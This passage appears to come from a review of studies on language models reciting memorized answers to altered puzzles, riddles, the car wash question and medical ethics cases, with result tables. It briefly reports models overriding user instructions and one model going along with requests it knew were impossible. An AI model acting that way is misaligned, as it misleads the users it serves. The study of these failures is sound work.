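Malek and colleagues next tested whether the models could do the easy reasoning at all. They chose 64 altered puzzles whose answers were numbers or simple categories, and had o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrite each one with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic and answer. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. People then checked the rewritten puzzles and edited some.

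| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). Inability therefore can't explain why a model first failed the puzzles it solved only in the new setting, though it may explain the puzzles it failed in both. Even in the new setting, the models got between 20% and 52% of these supposedly obvious questions wrong.

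The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. For o3, five points is about three problems. Malek and colleagues also kept an altered puzzle if large models failed it, but kept a rewritten one only if the model that had rewritten it could also solve it. This tended to select altered puzzles that were hard for models, for whatever reason, and rewrites that were easy for them, so some of the gain would probably have appeared even if the old wording had no effect. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 rewrote none of the puzzles and still gained eight and six points.

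The gain fits both the frequency account and the cue account, since the football version has no island, chameleons or colours and uses different numbers. However, one of o1's errors does seem to have been triggered by a single cue. Malek and colleagues found that the model had answered an altered puzzle about socks with the solution to a different sock puzzle. The two puzzles had little in common except their subject, so overall resemblance cannot have triggered the error. This single reply shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

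The results provide little evidence for or against the script account, because Malek and colleagues tested only post-trained models, with no base models for comparison. It is also hard to see why raters would have taught a model a set response to a puzzle about chameleons.

### Riddles with the trick taken out

Riddles depend on a trick, unlike logic puzzles, which have a method that a model can reuse. To test what happens when the trick is removed, Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Another original asks which is largest, a circle, a square or a triangle, and the answer is the triangle,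 because the word has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle.

Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each reply was right and whether it was literal or inventive (relying on wordplay or some other reinterpretation). A person independently coded 240 of the replies and mostly agreed with the model's judgments.

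The models got 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while 100 adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training.

Fascendini and colleagues tested how well each model knew the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot, because 20% often left it unclear which riddle the words came from, and 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply from knowing riddles in general. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more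 as nearly word for word.

| Model | Originals reproduced nearly word for word | Originals right | Altered riddles right | Inventive answers to altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% | 59% |
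| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% | 42% |

The figures in the last column are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between riddles. The same kind of adjustment slightly widens the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, to 98.8% on the originals and 30.1% on the altered riddles.

Models that reproduced more of the riddles also solved more of the originals. On the altered riddles, eight of the nine models showed the opposite pattern. The three that reproduced at most 10% of the originals got between 50% and 57% of the altered riddles right, and the five that reproduced at least 27% got between 35% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two Anthropic models, did much worse on the altered riddles than Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models also did worse on Memo Trap's altered quotations.

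Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorized the original riddles as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had, but it still solved 86% of the altered ones. A model can therefore memorize a riddle very well without giving the original answer to an altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues also looked at individual riddles. The more closely a model had reproduced a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. They estimated that for each standard deviation of closer reproduction, the odds of a right answer (its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one) were multiplied by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. From the average scores, these ratios would take a model from 85% to about 89% on the originals and from 51% to about 44% on the altered riddles.

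This is better evidence for the frequency account than the Unpuzzles scores, which include no measure of how well a model knew each original puzzle. But it also fits the cue account, and Fascendini and colleagues say they have not identified which features of a riddle trigger the error.

### One remembered answer or a habit of looking for tricks

The drop of seven points is much smaller than the gap of 34 between original and altered riddles. Part of the reason may be that the completion test measures memory for wording, and a model can know that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday without knowing exactly how the riddle goes. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle nearly word for word but closely paraphrased many of the others. The models may also have learned, more generally, that a question that sounds like a riddle needs a clever answer.

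A model that recalls one answer will reply that the horse is called Sunday, while a model with a general habit of looking for tricks may invent one that nobody has used for that riddle before. Under the frequency account, the first kind of recitation comes from learning a common answer and the second from learning a common task.

Fascendini and colleagues' results suggest that a habit of answering riddles inventively matters, but they do not separate it from recall of the original answer. Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive, and the coding did not distinguish replies that repeated the old trick from replies with a new one. A cleaner test would use questions that sound like riddles but are not based on any existing riddle, so an inventive answer could not be a remembered one.

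Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that this is not a failure, because nearly every riddle online has a trick and a model that answers as if there is one is making a reasonable statistical inference. In the Bayesian form of the frequency account, the model has a high prior that a riddle has a trick. The researchers reply that, whether this is called pattern matching or rational inference, the models do not check if the question they are given needs a trick.

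The reply is partly right. The models should drop even a sensible expectation when the question has an obvious literal answer, and in about half of the trials they did not. But their answers did change with the content, so it is fairer to say that they often give it too little weight than that they don't evaluate it. They gave inventive answers to 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hardly any to the altered ones.

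The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. Someone who asks how a cowboy could possibly arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday wants an explanation where none is needed, so a listener might well suspect a catch. The questions about the rectangle and Linda give no such reason for suspicion, since the rectangle is described as large and Linda's membership of the feminist movement is a stated fact.

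A further problem is that the old trick still works in some altered riddles. If the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, he can ride in on it and leave on a Monday. In another original riddle, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth. He can save himself by saying that he will be hanged, because neither punishment then fits the rule. In the altered version he goes free if he tells the truth, so any true statement will save him. But the old answer still creates a contradiction, since hanging him would make his statement true and freeing him would make it false.

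Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answer to each question. When they found cases like these, they added a more permissive answer key that also accepts the horse and the prisoner's paradox, and used it for their main results. The models did worse on altered riddles under both keys. But a riddle whose usual answer still fits is not really an altered problem, and the permissive key counts a recited answer to it as correct. The 50.7% therefore measures how often the models gave an acceptable answer, and is a weaker measure of how often they recited.

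### Puzzles that researchers trained the models on

In all these tests the experimenters could only estimate what a model had seen in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this problem by doing the training themselves, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each person makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. A computer program generated and solved the puzzles, and could change one statement so that the solution changed.

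They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini further on sets of up to 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people. With enough passes through the easier sets, GPT-4o mini solved nearly all the puzzles it had trained on. Xie and colleagues then measured memorization by comparing these puzzles with slightly changed versions:

memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles.

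A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after a change, scores 0.5. Scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. The models coped better with changes to the names or the order of the statements than with changes to what a statement claimed, which altered the puzzle's logic.

Xie and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the puzzle defined knights as liars. Accuracy fell almost to zero, below the one in eight expected from random guessing on a three-person puzzle, so the models probably kept applying the old rule. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. This resembles the cue account, since one word outweighs an explicit instruction. But the models had just been trained on hundreds of puzzles in which knights told the truth, so frequency would explain the result equally well.

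As training went on, the models memorized more puzzles and also got better at puzzles they had never seen, including ones with more or fewer people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles and their answers, with no worked solutions, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none before. A model that recites an answer may therefore still be able to reason. The memorization score counts failures on changed puzzles without checking whether the wrong answer was the memorized one, so it can rise when a model fails a changed eight-person puzzle simply because the puzzle is difficult.

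### Longer reasoning

In the Unpuzzles results, the four models that write out their reasoning before they answer (o1, o3, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) solved between 60% and 74% of the altered puzzles, and the other six solved between 18% and 49%. Reasoning may help a model notice the changed detail, but the reasoning models also tended to be newer and better in other ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version are a closer comparison, since they did about equally well on the originals in the smaller set of 64 puzzles. On the altered puzzles, the Thinking version scored 36% and Flash scored 53%. When the same logic was put in a new setting, the Thinking version scored 48% and Flash scored 70%. Reasoning did not help in this pair, but recitation probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Thinking version was at least as far behind without the familiar wording.

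Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made a similar comparison with 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. They found the following accuracies on the altered puzzles:

| Company | "Thinking" model | Accuracy | "Non-thinking" model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
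| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |

Each row compares two different models, so the gaps don't come from reasoning alone. The best model failed on two in five altered puzzles. The models labelled as thinking also missed some puzzles that the others solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 that Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 got wrong.

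Tests of more recent models have not settled the matter. Fascendini and colleagues state that none of their nine models used extended reasoning, but they turned it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. So the statement is true only if extended reasoning was off by default in the other eight. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons by default, that could explain why it did so much better on altered riddles than Claude Opus 4.6, which knew the originals equally well. The researchers also required a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to work through a riddle in the reply itself.

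Some work suggests that longer reasoning can even make this problem worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models working on mathematics and puzzles tend to follow a familiar line of reasoning even when the user's instructions call for something unusual. It attributes this to the models overriding the instructions rather than to an inability to solve the problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which examines how performance changes as models reason for longer, found that models can "overfit to problem framings". A model that recognizes a famous puzzle at the start may use its extra reasoning to work through the famous solution, as o1 did with the chameleons.

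The obvious experiment is to give the same model the same altered problems with reasoning on and off, and to count both recited and correct answers. None of the studies by Malek et al., Mukhopadhyay et al., or Fascendini et al. included it.

### Telling the model not to recite

A warning should help if models are only overlooking the changed detail. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a long prompt that told models to read the problem twice, use no memorized solutions, and assume no standard interpretation unless the problem stated one. It raised the accuracy of five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best of them, a small Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. The prompt also asked for step-by-step working and a final check, so the warning may not account for all of the gain. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which tested models on simple problems in Chinese with subtly changed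 conditions, found that performance fell by more than 50%. Neither extra instructions nor worked examples in the prompt fixed this.

One of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles suggests why a warning may not be enough. In the original, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each walks along an edge in a randomly chosen direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide and the probability is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One reply quoted the changed phrase and explicitly interpreted it as "randomly pick a direction".

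Judging by its reply, that model noticed the change but treated the phrase as a mistake and corrected it back to the original. This is closer to the frequency account than to the cue account. However, a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and a person might also correct the phrase because it is odd English.

*Recitation over Reasoning* leaves to future work the problem of finding a remedy that doesn't make models too strict about typing errors. A model that took every strange phrase literally would answer the ant puzzle correctly, but it would mishandle ordinary requests in which the user had typed the wrong word.

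## The car wash question: a distance outweighs the goal

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew more than 900 comments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

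Altered puzzles and riddles have a well-known original whose answer a model can recite. The car wash question had no such original, so a model that answers "walk" cannot be repeating the answer to one remembered problem. Something in the wording must suggest the answer, most obviously the short distance, which is usually a good reason to walk. The question can therefore test whether cues in the wording produce the answer, separately from memory of a single problem.

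The most widely quoted count comes from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 42 of the 53 models said "walk" when asked once. When Opper asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. A polling company gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving, so people who answer quickly also make this mistake.

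Some right answers came with reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food uses energy, and a count of right answers would include this reply. In ten further runs, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

### Scoring the choice and masking the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly. They used seven models that anyone can download and run: five of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They set the distance at 100 metres and worded the question in six ways. After each prompt they started the model's reply with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

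s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

The score is the log-odds of the wrong answer, walking, against the right one, driving. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. Since e^2.2 is about 9, a score of +2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, while +13.8 means about a million to one. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, with a score of −2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1.

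Li and colleagues repeated the test with a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Across the three scenarios, the six models together answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly, while a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly. The tyre scenario is a doubtful test because the supposedly right answer is to drive on a flat tyre.

They then changed one phrase at a time, either the distance or the goal of washing the car. They replaced it with a blank, a vaguer phrase (the distance became "not far from my home") or a phrase that suggested the opposite answer (the distance became "100km away", or the goal became "buy a coffee"). If the cue account is right, changing the cue phrase should matter much more than changing any other.

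All three changes to the distance moved every model towards driving. Changes to the goal mostly had smaller effects, in either direction. For the six models that failed, the contradicting distance had between 8.7 and 38 times the effect of the contradicting goal, but for the vaguer phrases the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Li and colleagues treat these results as a rough ranking only, because the replacements are not equally strong, and a hundred kilometres, for example, is an extreme change. Another weakness is that the destination was still a car wash when the goal was changed to buying a coffee, so the prompt still hinted at a car.

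### The sweep from 10 metres to 100 kilometres

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked at the same distances whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop. The sensible answer for the coffee shop changes from walking to driving as the distance grows, but for the car wash it is always driving.

If a model understood that the car has to be at the car wash, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Li and colleagues call this gating, because the goal would block the influence of the distance. Alternatively, the goal might only lower the score by some amount, while the distance keeps its usual effect. The car wash curve would then have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie below it.

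| Model | Car wash score at 100 m | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee: first distance favouring driving | Car wash: first distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
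| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

All seven models followed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. Li and colleagues describe the goal as shifting the decision without gating it. Qwen3-32B, for example, recommended driving to the car wash only at distances of 2 kilometres or more, although washing the car requires bringing it at any distance.

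GPT-OSS-120B's car wash score also fell with distance, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with, about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee 10 metres away. A shift about as large as in several other models was therefore enough to make it favour driving at every distance. It was right on this measure even though distance still affected its score.

Even that success depended on the method. In Wunderlich's test, where models wrote out a reason as well as a choice, the same model was right in one run out of ten. Starting the reply with "Final:" gives a model no room to reason in writing, and may also bias it towards one of the two words for reasons unrelated to the question. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 100 kilometres away. Such a bias would affect the comparison between the curves less than the scores themselves, because a constant preference for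 "walk" would raise both curves equally. But the prompts differ in more than the goal, so the car may not account for all of the shift.

In the car wash question, distance also outweighs the goal unusually often. Li and colleagues ran similar sweeps on six of the models, varying either the price at a shop that could not provide the service or the distance someone had to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes, but they were shifted far enough that most of the models chose correctly at every value.

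### How widespread the failure is

By the summer the question was famous. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says it no longer works as a test because "it's been learned." A later model may therefore say "drive" from memory. In July 2026 Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 other scenarios. Each scenario had two nearly identical versions, one with a hidden requirement and one without it, to check whether a model's choice changed. For instance, someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car and can walk.

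When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. On questions of the first kind, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Some models therefore still make this mistake on questions other than the original.

The models also made the opposite mistake. In the versions without a requirement, they still chose the option it would have called for 12% to 39% of the time, compared with about 10% for the human raters. The mistake was no more common in the scenarios that resembled the car wash than in the others, which suggests that the models weren't just reciting "drive" from the viral question.

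Distracting details can hide other requirements too. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 impossible requests padded with numbers that suggest a calculation. The requests fell into four types: a tool without the necessary property (carrying water in a slotted spoon), an unsuitable setting (fuelling an electric car at a petrol station), a violation of time or biology (buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain) and a substitute that the rules do not allow (paying with a photograph of banknotes).

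Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognizing the problem and declining the request in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. The rate fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose, as the cue account predicts, though requests with more figures may also have been harder in other ways. They selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the percentages do not measure how often models fail in everyday use.

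Many of the failures do not fit the cue account. In 44% of its replies, GLM-5.1 recognized that the request was impossible and went along with it anyway, so the figures had not hidden the problem. The model may have been too willing to do what the user asked, which preference training could encourage. When Wu and colleagues gave four of the models such requests again, either pointing out the problem or asking only about the relevant fact, over 90% of the replies were correct. They conclude that the original framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. But the models had already shown this knowledge in their original replies to these requests, so the result provides little evidence about the cases in which they never mentioned the problem.

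### Getting the right answer back

Jo tried to get the right answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the instructions before the question. Without instructions, the model was wrong in all 20 runs. When Jo told it that the user's car was parked in the driveway, along with other facts about the user, it was right in 6 of 20 runs. When Jo instead told it to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right in 17 of 20. In all 17, the model described the task as being about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as being about the person.

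The goal was already in the prompt, but it affected the choice much more once the model had restated it. Whether the model restates the goal before or after answering also matters. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the short instructions. When the same method was part of a longer prompt that told the model to put its main point first, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

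These experiments cover one question and two models from the same company. Jo also did not include a version in which walking was right, so the instructions may have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on four models with their paired scenarios. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the ability to tell the two versions apart, by only four percentage points. Wu and colleagues found larger gains from warnings, but all their requests were impossible, so a model that became more likely to object to any request would have scored better too.

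### Trigger words and grammatical patterns

Researchers had found earlier that single words could change a model's answer. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when someone changes words that do not affect the logic. They gave models pairs of problems and counted the pairs in which only the original was solved (n₁₂) and those in which only the changed version was solved (n₂₁). A model that ignores the irrelevant words should produce about as many of one as of the other. The test statistic is

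z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

If a model solved only the original in 40 pairs and only the changed version in 15, z would be about −3.4, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

In one test, models saw the Linda problem as a worked example and then answered a new question of the same kind. All of them did worse when the character in the example was called Bob instead of Linda. In another test, GPT-4 and Claude did worse on a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses when the horses became bunnies. Models also reasoned worse about the probability of events in a singer's career when the singer was called Taylor Swift instead of Lauren.

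Changing one word leaves most of a famous puzzle in place, so these comparisons isolate a cue better than a complete retelling does. But the right answer stayed the same in each pair, so these were not altered problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a case closer to recitation. The models it tested solved classic probability problems almost perfectly but did over 20% worse on average when the wording or story changed. They also made errors on a problem whose right answer was not to switch, the opposite of the classic solution. Some of the stronger models recognized the source of a disguised problem, so models can sometimes recall the original even without its familiar words.

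A sentence's grammatical pattern can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" To study this, they trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 sentences in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. For example, one pattern always went with countries and another with genres.

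The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the pattern it had seen with them, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject area. Within the familiar pattern, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, but random words that kept the pattern lowered accuracy to 13%, so the Paris example overstates what grammar can do alone. Accuracy fell in unfamiliar patterns whether training started from a base model or an instruction-tuned one, so the effect does not depend on preference training. Shaib and colleagues also found drops in GPT-4o, but could not confirm that it had trained on the data they used to test it.

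### Is a cue a frequency effect under another name?

A model must have learned from text that short distances go with walking. Wunderlich calls this a learned heuristic, and Shaib and colleagues' experiment with grammatical patterns shows how such an association can form. They made a pattern common in one subject area, and it then influenced the answer even when the words around it had changed. If the frequency account covers anything a model learned because it was common, every cue effect is also a frequency effect.

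The car wash question rules out the version of the frequency account in which the model recalls the answer to one particular problem, at least for models trained before February 2026. In a more general version, the model gives the usual answer to questions of this kind. That explains the error if the kind is "short journeys, on foot or by car". But people who write about having a car washed presumably almost always drive it there, so if the kind is "trips to a car wash", the usual answer should be the right one. The frequency account has to explain why the model follows the broader pattern. The cue account suggests that it does so because the question states the distance outright but leaves the reader to infer that the car must come too.

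In the sweep, the coffee score also estimates the prior, and the drop from the coffee score to the car wash score estimates the weight of the decisive detail, the goal. At 10 metres, Qwen3-4B's score fell from +26.7 to +12.8, so the goal reduced the odds of walking by a factor of about a million, but the model still preferred walking. In the six models that failed, the goal cancelled between about a third and two thirds of the preference for walking. This counts against a cue account in which the decisive detail has almost no influence. It fits equally well with the weaker claim that the distance outweighs the goal and with a Bayesian frequency account.

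One result from the masking test slightly favours the cue account. When "not far from my home" replaced "just 100m away", every model moved towards driving, although both phrases describe a short distance. If the models were only applying a rule about short distances, the exact wording should matter less, but "not far" could also mean a kilometre.

The script account remains largely untested here, since nobody compared base models with their post-trained versions on the car wash question. Raters may well have rewarded advice to walk more and save fuel, and Jo classed about a fifth of the failures as justifications of this kind. The curves show that the answers change with distance, so the models aren't giving one fixed response to the topic, but a learned habit of recommending walking for short trips would produce curves much like these.

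## Medical ethics cases and moral scenarios with one fact changed

The script account predicts the most recitation on subjects where raters held firm views. Raters probably had no firm views about chameleons or car washes, so medical ethics is a better test. Its textbook cases, such as parents refusing treatment for their child, have a standard discussion and often a standard verdict, and changing one fact can settle them.

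Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, gave several language models deliberately altered puzzles and medical ethics cases. They posted the preprint in the month OpenAI released o1 and published a later version in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where two of the four authors work, published a summary of that version.

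### The surgeon who is the boy's father

One of the puzzles was the surgeon riddle. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they assume that surgeons are men. In the altered version, only the boy is hurt, and the prompt identifies his father as the surgeon and his mother as a social worker. The models still named the mother as the surgeon.

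Models might have failed the chameleon puzzle because they couldn't do the easy reasoning it required. In these cases the prompt states the answer, so inability is a very unlikely explanation.

A conversation that a user shared from Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, suggests that very little of the riddle has to remain to prompt the memorized answer. The user left out the accident and the hospital and described an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". Le Chat answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added that the riddle highlights gender biases. Answering that the boy has two fathers would have fit the facts, but the question needed no clever solution because the user had already identified the surgeon as the boy's father.

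Both the frequency account and the cue account predict "mother", because the riddle is widely known and the surgeon's exclamation is distinctive enough to cue it. The remark about gender bias could come from retellings of the riddle, which usually explain its point, or from post-training, if raters rewarded replies that draw attention to stereotypes. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would help to decide between these explanations.

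The riddle is also not really a moral problem, because nobody asks what the surgeon ought to do. Evidence on whether models recite in moral cases has to come from the other items.

### Consent that the parents have already given

In a classic case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child, and the doctors must decide whether to override them. Soffer and colleagues changed the case so that the parents had already consented. According to Mount Sinai, many models still recommended overriding the refusal. In other cases, a patient had already disclosed the critical information, but the models still discussed the usual ethical dilemma as if the patient had not.

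In the transfusion case, the child receives blood under both the recited answer and the right one. But a doctor who followed the recited answer would start a dispute with parents who agree to the transfusion. o1 made a similar mistake on the chameleon question, where it reached the correct answer using the original puzzle's method.

The disclosure cases are harder to score because the model recites a debate about confidentiality and gives no verdict to check against the original case's. Reviewing the arguments is not necessarily wrong, and a cautious doctor might want the reminder. Counting errors would require a rule for deciding when a reply treats a settled question as open, and the preprint does not describe one.

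Soffer and colleagues favour the frequency account, attributing the failures to "heavily repeated training examples". They suggest that even models trained to reason step by step may fall back on very common sequences of text. But they did not measure how common each case is or how well the models remembered it. The cue account could also explain the failures, since religious parents, a sick child and a transfusion together strongly suggest a refusal.

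These are the first experiments whose results the script account might also help explain. Raters may have preferred replies that weigh several considerations before reaching a view, and a model trained on those preferences would discuss both sides of any question in medical ethics, even a settled one. A newly invented dilemma could test this. If the prompt resolves the dilemma and the model still debates it, memory of a famous case cannot be the reason.

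### What the medical study can establish

The text of the preprint gives no error rates. It says that the models "frequently defaulted to familiar solutions" and that o1 recognized the twist "in only a few instances". Mount Sinai writes that "some" models failed the surgeon riddle and "many" failed the transfusion case. Readers cannot tell from these descriptions whether a model failed once in ten attempts or every time.

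The preprint uses items chosen by hand to challenge default assumptions, so its results do not show how often a model would misread an ordinary patient's case. It also reports no matched originals, reworded controls or base models. By contrast, Suhana Bedi and colleagues altered 68 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark so that each could be compared with its original. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

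The missing controls weaken claims about why models recite more than the claim that they recite. The answers "mother" and "override the refusal" contradict the altered prompts and match the original problems, so they are good evidence of recitation, at least in models from 2024. But all the tested systems had gone through post-training, and each altered case kept the topic, the famous wording and the main cues together, so every explanation predicts the same errors.

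### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In a second group of experiments, people and models read short descriptions of behaviour and rated how ethical the behaviour was. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 such scenarios, and suggested that models might replace human participants in some research. Sarah Schröder, Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues disagreed, arguing in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025) that the match might depend on familiar wording.

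The researchers reworded 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning, in one case by replacing a single letter. A group of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times each: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

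The table gives average ratings for five of the scenarios, in shortened wording.

| Original | Reworded | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
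| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | Its key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Took a shortcut on the marathon course in order to win | Ran on the course in order to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

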